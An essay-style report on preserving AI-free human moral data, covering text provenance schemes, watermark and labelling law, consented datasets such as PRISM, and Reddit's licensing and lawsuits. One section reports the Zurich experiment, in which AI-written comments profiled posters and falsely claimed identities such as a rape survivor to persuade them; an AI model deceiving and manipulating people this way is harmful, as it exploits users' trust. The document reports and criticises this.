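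The log also reveals things the writer decided not to publish. Suppose the bus driver typed that some nights he had hoped his wife would die, and then deleted the sentence. A collector of moral data would find that sentence valuable, which gives the driver a reason to refuse keystroke logging. The collector could keep only summary figures, such as the number and length of the pauses, but then nobody could check them against the original log.

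### Signed metadata and plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed provenance records to files. A program computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash and claims about where the content came from into a record called a manifest, then signs the manifest with a secret key. A reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the reader knows that the holder of the key made those claims about exactly this content. The claims can still be false, since someone could sign a manifest saying that she wrote a letter that a chatbot wrote for her.

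An image file can contain a photograph's manifest, but plain text has nowhere to store one. Copying a paragraph from a web page into an email transfers only the characters, not any metadata in the page.

*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes how C2PA gets around this by hiding the manifest among the characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the visible character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest can be encoded as one of these characters. A 3,000-byte manifest would add 3,000 invisible characters to a comment with perhaps 900 visible ones.

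*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a software library that does this, claims that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. They don't survive retyping, and a website that strips out unusual characters would delete them. Constable and Hadley, writing for the committee that maintains Unicode, say the scheme breaks the standard's own rules for variation selectors. They report that Unicode's experts think information about AI use belongs in a document's markup, and that earlier attempts to store such information in invisible characters went badly.

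A manifest can also sit in a separate repository, but then a reader who finds a paragraph separated from its source has to locate the right record. A code computed from the text could help. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes a public registry, run by a company in Milan, that uses the International Standard Content Code, a "digital fingerprint" derived from the work instead of from its metadata. Anyone who has the text can recompute the code after the metadata is gone. They can use it to identify the registered work, but not to learn how its author wrote it.

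### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who has only one such account. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives out one credential. The holder can prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing her name or letting websites connect her accounts.

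World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's eyes instead of their passports. Its device photographs the iris, converts the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled, so nobody can register twice. The project has enrolled more than ten million people, but several regulators have objected. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in March 2024, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. Governments are also building identity systems, and EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

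Credentials like these would have stopped the college student who submitted 7.7 million comments on net neutrality. They do much less against chatbots. The woman with the copied letter is a real person and passes every check. A holder could also rent out her credential or let an AI agent post with it. Credentials also don't make opinions independent, since 1,000 verified people may all have consulted the same chatbot.

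### Timestamps, archives and witnesses

To get a trusted timestamp, an author sends the hash of a text to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. C2PA calls this "proof of existence" at a given time. The text stays private. A service can also make its own records hard to forge. Every week from 1995, the company Surety summarised its customers' documents in a hash and printed it in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, someone would have had to change the copies of the newspaper in every library.

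A timestamp gives the latest date at which someone could have written the text. A stamp from 2021 is excellent evidence that ChatGPT had no part in it, but nobody can get one now. If a family finds a grandfather's diary from 1998 and has it stamped today, the stamp shows only that the diary exists today. The dates in a file's metadata are a poor substitute because, as *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* points out, people can easily change them.

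Timestamps are more useful for protecting an archive that already exists. If a library publishes the hashes of all its pre-2022 holdings now, readers in 2040 can tell whether anyone has altered or inserted a page since. Depositing a new text with the library works similarly, and a librarian can also record who brought it in. But the library would accept and stamp the woman's letter like any other.

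Only supervision, with phones collected and questions asked without notice, gives direct evidence of whether a model helped. The supervisor can also seal the answers or timestamp their hashes the same day. The woman couldn't copy her letter under these conditions, though she could repeat an argument she remembered. A reader who wasn't present has to trust the supervisor, so the collector would need outside observers or unannounced inspections, as an examination board does.

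### Marks on machine-written text

Governments have mostly taken the opposite approach, requiring AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. It also requires organisations that publish AI text on matters of public interest to label it visibly. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

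The EU changed the timetable weeks before these duties were due to begin. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the European Parliament approved a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the resulting dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Systems new to the market must mark their output, and publishers must label AI text on matters of public interest |
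| 2 December 2026 | Systems that were on the market before 2 August must also mark their output |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work with one another's |

A chatbot that people were already using in July could therefore lawfully leave its text unmarked until December. Text in circulation before 2 August never has to carry a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt. The content of the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) was approved on 20 July, but when the duties began, the guidelines still needed formal adoption in all the EU's languages before they could apply.

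The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the details for text. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories must mark most material with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, but free-form text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. They must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Very short text is exempt. The typical comment on a moral forum is probably near or below 200 tokens.

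Unlike metadata, a watermark in the choice of words can survive copying by hand. If the woman copied the chatbot's answer exactly, her handwritten letter would still contain the watermark, and someone who typed the letter into the right detector could find it. But Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts, so the newspaper's letters editor might not have access to one. Freshfields says that media organisations and independent researchers must get free access without limits on volume, which should help the editor.

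The duty to add a visible label covers even less text. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written editorial on assisted dying without a label, as long as an editor reads it and takes responsibility for it. Freshfields adds that publishers have to document their review procedure but not each review. People who use AI for personal purposes, such as the woman writing to the newspaper, don't have to label their text either.

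China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must add visible labels to AI text and hidden ones to file metadata. Online platforms check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label, they describe the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares AI use, and as suspected of being AI-generated when they only detect traces of generation. Users can ask a company for text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the company must keep a record of this for at least six months.

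### Why an absent mark proves little

China's platforms have three categories for AI content and none for human content, so a text that fits none of the three has no label. Europe's rules don't certify human authorship either. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that under the guidelines, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, so companies should not process information about the creator to mark it.

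A letter can lack a watermark for many reasons other than human authorship. It may date from the nearly four years between ChatGPT's release and August 2026. It may come from an open model run at home with the watermark switched off. It may be too short to carry a detectable watermark, or its sender may have reworded or translated it. The AI Act also exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. And if a writer takes only an argument from a chatbot and words it herself, her text will have no watermark.

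These gaps multiply. As an invented example, suppose a model wrote 25% of a newspaper's letters. If 80% of those came from companies that add watermarks, half of these were long enough to carry one, and rewording left 70% of the marks intact, then a detector would find a mark in 28% of the AI letters. Removing them would lower the AI share of the collection from 25% to about 19%, so the filter would leave most of the AI letters in place even if the detector never made a mistake. Watermarks are much more useful for identifying AI text than for certifying human text, because a valid watermark in a long letter is strong evidence that a model wrote much of it.

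### Who would hold a clean collection

In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Maurice Chiodo, John Burden, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan and five colleagues treat clean text as a problem of unequal access. Companies that gathered data before 2022 have a supply that is almost certainly clean, and newcomers can't go back and collect their own. Firms that run email, messaging or grammar-checking services have even more, because they hold old private text that never appeared on the web. Established AI companies also constantly collect new human judgments as millions of users rate answers with a thumbs up or down.

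The authors doubt that existing law would open these collections. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that the holder dominates a market, abuses this position by refusing access, and has no good justification. Such cases take years, and the holder can plead privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Start-ups that depend on investors seldom want to fight a large technology company in court for that long. Germany created a special rule for access to data in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective.

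They therefore propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, that would store whatever pre-2022 data it could get and keep adding new data that it could verify as uncontaminated. The law could compel large holders of data to share it. AI developers would pay a royalty each time they trained on the collection, and a fund would pass part of the money to the main contributors. Use for non-commercial research might be free. For sensitive material, they suggest federated learning, in which a model trains on the data where it is stored and only the changes to the model are sent elsewhere.

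The paper also suggests that data from 2024 might still be clean enough for training. That may be right for a general model, but the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues measured imply that about a tenth of web pages contained AI text by the end of 2024, which is a lot for anyone who wants to know what people think without AI's help.

The case for compelling companies to share rests heavily on model collapse, and it has become weaker. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers think a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. If this holds for large language models, newcomers need much less clean text than the proposal assumes. It would not help someone who studies moral opinion, because a single letter about euthanasia shows only what its writer thinks, even if it keeps a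 model from producing gibberish.

Privacy is the most serious objection to the proposal. Private messages almost certainly contain some of the best moral data. The man who cancelled on his sister presumably wrote to her as well as to the forum, and his message to her would show whether and how he apologised. Neither of them agreed to let an AI company train a model on it. Federated learning would keep the message on its original server, but a model could still memorise parts of it. The proposal itself warns that a central store could leak and that an attacker could deliberately contaminate it. A few thousand false letters would do more damage there than on the open web, because everyone would trust the collection.

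Governments and companies would also have reason to fight for control of the trustee, because it would decide what counts as verified human text and therefore whose testimony is included. If the trustee accepted only people with a state-issued credential, it would exclude undocumented migrants and dissidents who avoid official systems, and a government could silence a critic by withdrawing his credential. A private trustee could favour the companies that fund it. The paper says that the trustee must stay politically independent for decades and that several competing collections would be better than one. Competition would make it harder for any one government or company to control the record, but it would also leave more copies of private letters to steal.

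### PRISM and its successors

Researchers already collect new moral judgments on a smaller scale, with consent and with information about who gave them. The best-known example is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and described in their own words how an AI model should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models, some on any subject they liked and others about values or controversial issues. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

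PRISM has much of what a certified collection would need. A reader can see which judgments came from the same person, when they were given, and the person's age, country and religion if they chose to state them. The samples from Britain and the United States match the census on several characteristics. But the participants all wrote in English, and in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

The project can't show that participants wrote without AI help. Its files flag personal details, offensive language and languages other than English, but not AI help. If Sehgal and colleagues' estimate that Prolific workers use ChatGPT for 1% of submissions also held here, about 15 of the 1,500 participants would have had help. Every participant read chatbots' answers throughout the conversations, so the descriptions from the opening survey are the better record of what people thought beforehand.

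Later projects are larger or ask for more explanation. For Community Alignment, released in 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. This is a problem for any dataset in which people choose between a model's answers, because if every answer advises the man to apologise to his sister, nobody can record the view that he owes her no apology. The researchers therefore had models produce deliberately different answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. Also in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their rankings. It has since released CoVal, a dataset in which members of the public also wrote criteria for judging the answers. None of these projects appears to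 have published an estimate of how many participants had a chatbot's help.

A supervised version would cost more, but perhaps not much more. As a rough example, paying 1,500 people £10 each for an hour online costs £15,000 before fees. If rooms, staff and travel raised that to £40 a person, the total would be £60,000. At 500 words each, they would write 750,000 words, or about a million tokens. A research council could afford to repeat this every year and ask about whatever had become controversial since the last round. Matching the earlier guess of 10 billion tokens of openly moral text would take 10,000 such rounds and £600 million.

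Collections of this size are therefore too small for pretraining but large enough for later training, where a fairly small set of examples can determine a model's position. Whoever chooses the 1,500 people thus has a great deal of influence. Kirk and colleagues drew a similar lesson from PRISM, where the choice of participants partly determined which models scored highest.

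## Closing moral discussion forums to AI training

Strangers on r/AmItheAsshole describe and judge each other's quarrels for free, whereas projects such as PRISM have to recruit and pay every participant. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), the forum grew from 234 posts in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020, and the average number of comments per post rose from about 11 to 80.

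Many of the quarrels on these forums are too small for books. One poster had put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and another had told a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) argued in *Scruples* that fiction and non-fiction both misrepresent the situations people face, because writers choose what to report. Closing such a forum to AI developers might protect its users, but it would also remove ordinary disputes from training data.

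### How posts became labels

Lourie and colleagues built a dataset of 32,766 quarrels with 626,714 verdicts from posts dated November 2018 to April 2019. They filtered out deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts. A program then searched the replies for the forum's codes and counted the verdicts. It counted only direct replies to the post, partly to keep the verdicts independent, though people could still have read earlier verdicts before writing their own.

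In one post, an insurance salesperson in a company uniform comes to the author's door with flyers. The author says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and shuts the door. A friend calls this rude, while the author thinks it saved everyone time. All seven people who gave a verdict cleared the author, so Scruples records seven votes for "other is wrong". Lourie and colleagues take "other" to mean the salesperson, but the label would fit the friend equally well. Seven votes is also a small sample, though the median post had only eight. If 35% of the forum's members had blamed the author, there would still have been a 5% chance that seven random voters would all clear them.

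The researchers wanted a model to predict how the votes would split as well as which verdict would win. For each verdict j, the model outputs a positive number α(j), and its predicted share of the votes is

share(j) = α(j) / (sum of all the α values)

With two verdicts, values of 1 and 1 predict an even split, and so do 50 and 50. But 50 and 50 indicate high confidence that people disagree, while 1 and 1 make every possible split equally likely. The best model of 2020 had a prediction error of 1.03, and the researchers estimated that a perfect forecaster would have an error of 0.74. By a rough calculation, always predicting the forum's overall vote shares, regardless of the post, would have given an error of about 1.13, so the model had learned little about particular quarrels.

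*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues and other moral concepts. Its longer everyday cases come from r/AmItheAsshole posts on which nearly all voters agreed. Choosing these posts gives clear answers to test a model against, but it leaves out the disputes that divided voters, which Scruples was designed to keep.

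Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions, was trained on 1.7 million judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) lists four datasets as their source, including part of ETHICS but not Scruples, and says that paid crowdworkers made the judgments. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) traces Delphi's training data to forums such as Reddit. Both accounts can be right, because forum users supplied many of the situations and crowdworkers judged them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that such a model could at best mimic the population its data came from. For Delphi, that population was mostly paid crowdworkers.

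The forum's verdicts are skewed as well. In a sample from Scruples, 54.4% of the votes blamed someone else and 29.8% blamed the poster. People may prefer to post quarrels they expect to win, and readers hear only their side. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites earlier research in which men and older people received harsher verdicts. Scruples gives no information about the voters' age, sex or country.

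These datasets are now historical, and researchers use the forum mainly to test chatbots. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite posts as requests of at most 100 words ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" The instructions were to leave out the poster's age and gender and to turn conflicts with a partner into conflicts with a friend. Because these edits change the case, a chatbot's verdict may differ from the forum's.

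### Three kinds of closure

A forum can bar AI companies from training on its text, bar its members from posting AI text, or bar outsiders from copying anything, and it can have one of these rules without the others. The debating forum r/ChangeMyView, for example, forbids undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators say that OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum to study persuasion. Reddit, which runs the forum, has restricted copying while selling the right to train on the text.

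In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, the interface through which other programs read the site. Thousands of forums went private in June in protest, and in July Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Google bought a licence in early 2024, for about $60 million a year according to Reuters. Reddit reported in a February 2024 stock-market filing that its data licences were worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. OpenAI bought a licence in May.

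In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, save only Reddit's home page. Reddit said it was doing this because AI companies had been taking its posts from the archive. The limit also makes date filtering harder, because an independent copy is the best evidence of when someone wrote a post.

Other websites have also closed to AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of C4 and other large web corpora by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that in less than a year, sites holding about 5% of the tokens had restricted them through robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away. Terms of service restricted nearly 45% of the tokens. The paper warned that such restrictions would shift training data towards older text and away from news and forums.

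### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic on 4 June 2025, alleging that the company had used bots to copy posts after being told to stop. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the claims and promised to defend itself vigorously. Anthropic later argued that federal law overrode Reddit's state-law claims because the case was really about copyright. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reports that a federal court rejected this argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court.

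Anthropic repeated its argument that copyright law preempts Reddit's claims at a hearing of nearly two hours, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). A San Francisco judge largely rejected the argument in September, as Berg (2026) reports in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) explains that Reddit's main claims, such as breach of contract, involve more than unauthorised copying, though it attributes the ruling to a federal court, apparently by mistake. The ruling doesn't decide whether Anthropic is liable.

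In a second suit, filed in October 2025, Reddit (2025) accused three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of disguising their programs as ordinary people to copy Reddit material from Google results. It says they opened almost three billion pages of results containing that material in two weeks. Reddit also sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. To catch Perplexity, Reddit had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it says Perplexity's answers contained the post within hours.

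Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that three of Reddit's six claims survived a first challenge, including the claim that SerpApi and Perplexity got around a technical barrier. The court held that Google's tests for bots can count as such a barrier under US copyright law even though any person can read the same pages. It compared the tests to a door that opens only for a home's residents. In December 2026 a judge also largely refused to dismiss Oxylabs from the case, according to *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026). One scraping company has filed counterclaims, arguing that the posts belong to Reddit's users and that Reddit restricts access to them anticompetitively, according to *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

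### The Zurich experiment

None of these measures stops someone from posting AI text. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says they used dozens of accounts, and PC Gamer reports more than 1,700 comments.

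After the researchers contacted them, the forum's moderators described the design in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). One model inferred a poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another used this profile to write a reply. The researchers read every comment before posting it. One AI account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

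The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but had warned the lead researcher. The university also promised stricter checks. Reddit made legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media, and the researchers later decided not to publish. PC Gamer's headline repeats their claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, but nobody can check this properly without a published paper.

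The experiment is evidence against the hope that closing a forum to training would keep it human. The researchers broke an existing rule, and their motive had nothing to do with selling text to AI developers. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, but says it learned of the experiment only afterwards. The moderators left the remaining comments up so that members could read them in context. A crawler could copy the fabricated testimony of a rape survivor without copying the separate post that exposes it.

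### AI text in advice forums

Moderators already doubted that they could find all the AI text in their forums, as the title of the study *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) suggests. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on 9 million long comments posted from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit forums, including r/ChangeMyView and r/AITAH, which is similar to r/AmItheAsshole. AI text was rare overall but made up between 8 and 9% of comments in one forum's peak month.

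That peak came from r/teenagers, where the detector had flagged comments as AI text even before ChatGPT's release. The researchers attribute this to older text generators, but the comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, so some may have been false positives. Debating forums had the least AI text. Among them, r/politics had the most, but its monthly share never exceeded 1.3%. Support and advice forums had more, though those about suicide and mental health had very little.

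The true rates were probably higher. The researchers counted a comment only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%, and lowering this threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. They also excluded comments under 250 tokens, which removed about three quarters of all comments, probably including most short verdicts.

Votes may not filter out AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. The difference was significant in 26, and AI comments scored higher in 25 of these. Ten were from r/relationship_advice. The comparison didn't account for topic or for how popular the writer was, so it doesn't prove that readers prefer AI advice. But anyone who treats the top-voted reply as a community's judgment could be using a reply written by a chatbot.

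*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no sign that AI text was taking over answers in forums where people seek information. In a sample of 223,775 comments, machine-written ones fell by 5.7% relative to other forums. That comparison would miss a rise that affected both kinds of forum equally, and the study was not about moral advice. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for r/AmItheAsshole in 2026.

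### What closure might protect

Consent is the most obvious reason to close a forum to training. The man who wrote about his sister in 2019 wanted strangers' opinions and had no reason to expect that his story would help build a chatbot. Reddit accuses Anthropic of training on users' data "without ever requesting their consent", but Reddit itself sold licences to Google and OpenAI, relying on a general user agreement rather than asking each poster. A forum that took consent seriously would ask people when they post and let them refuse, though the people they write about, such as the sister, would still have no say.

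Closure might also make people more candid. In the New York case, the court found that Reddit's delete button lets people speak openly about subjects such as addiction, trauma and relationships, and that scrapers undermine it. The court's point has some merit, because nobody can easily delete a post from a trained model. A current model can also sometimes name a very active Reddit user from a single comment, as Desai and colleagues found.

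Deletion was never complete on r/AmItheAsshole, because a bot copies each post into the comments so that readers can see the original after an edit. Lourie and colleagues used these copies to recover the posts' first versions. A ban on training also does little for a woman who is afraid that her sister will recognise their quarrel in her post. No one seems to have compared how openly people write in forums with and without such a ban, though the comparison would be useful.

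A third reason is that training gives people a motive to plant text. A company that sells funeral plans, for example, might post dozens of invented family quarrels in which the relative who refused to buy a plan turns out to be selfish. Those posts would be worth less to the company if no model learned from the forum, but they would still influence human readers. AI search engines such as Perplexity can also retrieve posts to answer a question without training on them. A ban would have to cover retrieval as well, and Reddit's licence with Google covers the display of posts in search results.

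### What closure would cost

Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes such restrictions as toll booths on the open internet. On this view, the richest companies keep their access and everyone else loses it. This fairly describes what Reddit has done so far, but the objection doesn't apply to closing a forum to every company or offering every company the same terms. Reddit has little reason to do either, because both would cost it money.

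Researchers lose access too, which was one of Speer's reasons for ending wordfreq, but the loss is only partial. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* collected its posts from 2025 through Reddit's API, and La Cava and colleagues obtained every comment in their 51 forums from a bulk archive. A forum could also let researchers work under a contract that forbids training, but someone would then have to decide who counts as a researcher. A student checking the forum's verdicts for bias would probably have more trouble getting approved than a university laboratory would.

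The effect on models could be the greater harm. If new posts are unavailable, developers can keep using old copies, and models may keep repeating moral judgments from 2019. Open sources such as company websites and press releases would also make up a larger share of the newer text, and these contain few admissions of treating someone badly. Old forum posts don't cover newer disputes, such as those over a dead mother's chatbot, and a forum would be one of the first places where people described them. Supporters of closure can reply that old posts are plentiful and cover most kinds of quarrel.

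### A sealed reference set

Even if a whole forum can't be closed to developers, a smaller collection that no model has seen could show how far models' moral judgments move away from people's over time. Published text is less suitable for this because models may have memorised it, and researchers often make the problem worse by sharing their data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, for instance, promises to release its dilemmas and the models' verdicts, which later models could then train on.

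To build a sealed set, an institution could collect several thousand recent quarrels with the writers' consent and ask a supervised panel to judge each one and give reasons. It would store everything offline and test new models each year on unused cases, preferably on its own machines, since sending a case to a company's server discloses it. Suppose models agree with the panel's majority on 80% of the cases in one year and 77% the next. With 2,000 cases a year, the margin of error on the change is about 2.5 percentage points, so the drop is probably real, but with 500 it is about 5 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

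If models began to agree less with the panel's verdicts, either the models or people's views could have changed, so the institution would also have to put some old cases to new panels. If the new verdicts were closer than the old ones to those chatbots had given earlier, that would be some evidence that chatbots had influenced people, though people could have changed their minds for other reasons. Models would eventually score worse for agreeing with current public opinion if a sealed set kept only its first panel's verdicts.

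A public forum is a poor source for such a set because strangers must be able to read a quarrel to judge it, and anyone who can read it can copy it. The cases could come from a members-only forum or from interviews, but a smaller and less varied group would write and judge them. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, so outside auditors would need to inspect the cases and the panel's instructions.

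### Who could enforce a seal

The institution could bind its staff, panel members and visiting researchers by contract. It could also plant a few invented quarrels with unusual details in the set, as Reddit did with its test post for Perplexity. If a model later reproduced those details, someone must have leaked the set. If no model reproduced them, the set could still have leaked, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

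The lawsuits suggest that a forum that is already public can act against future copying by claiming that a scraper broke its user agreement or got around a technical barrier. So far the courts have mostly decided only that Reddit may pursue such claims, and a small forum run by volunteers could hardly afford to. A request in robots.txt costs nothing, but *Consent in Crisis* notes accusations that several AI developers had bypassed such requests.

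Text that others have already copied is much harder to keep out of AI training. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind CommonPool, a large dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and found rules for Common Crawl's crawler in 353,000 robots.txt files. Common Crawl respects such rules, so site owners probably added them after the crawler had copied their pages, according to the paper. Those rules can prevent another visit, but they don't remove the earlier copy or the datasets made from it.

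A court or regulator can order a known company to delete data, and sometimes the models trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Compliance is harder to check. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, the judge considered an answer in which Claude said it did not know whether the company had deleted Reddit users' data. A chatbot's statements about its own training are unreliable, so an inspector would need the company's storage records. No inspector could check the records of everyone who has downloaded Scruples since 2020.
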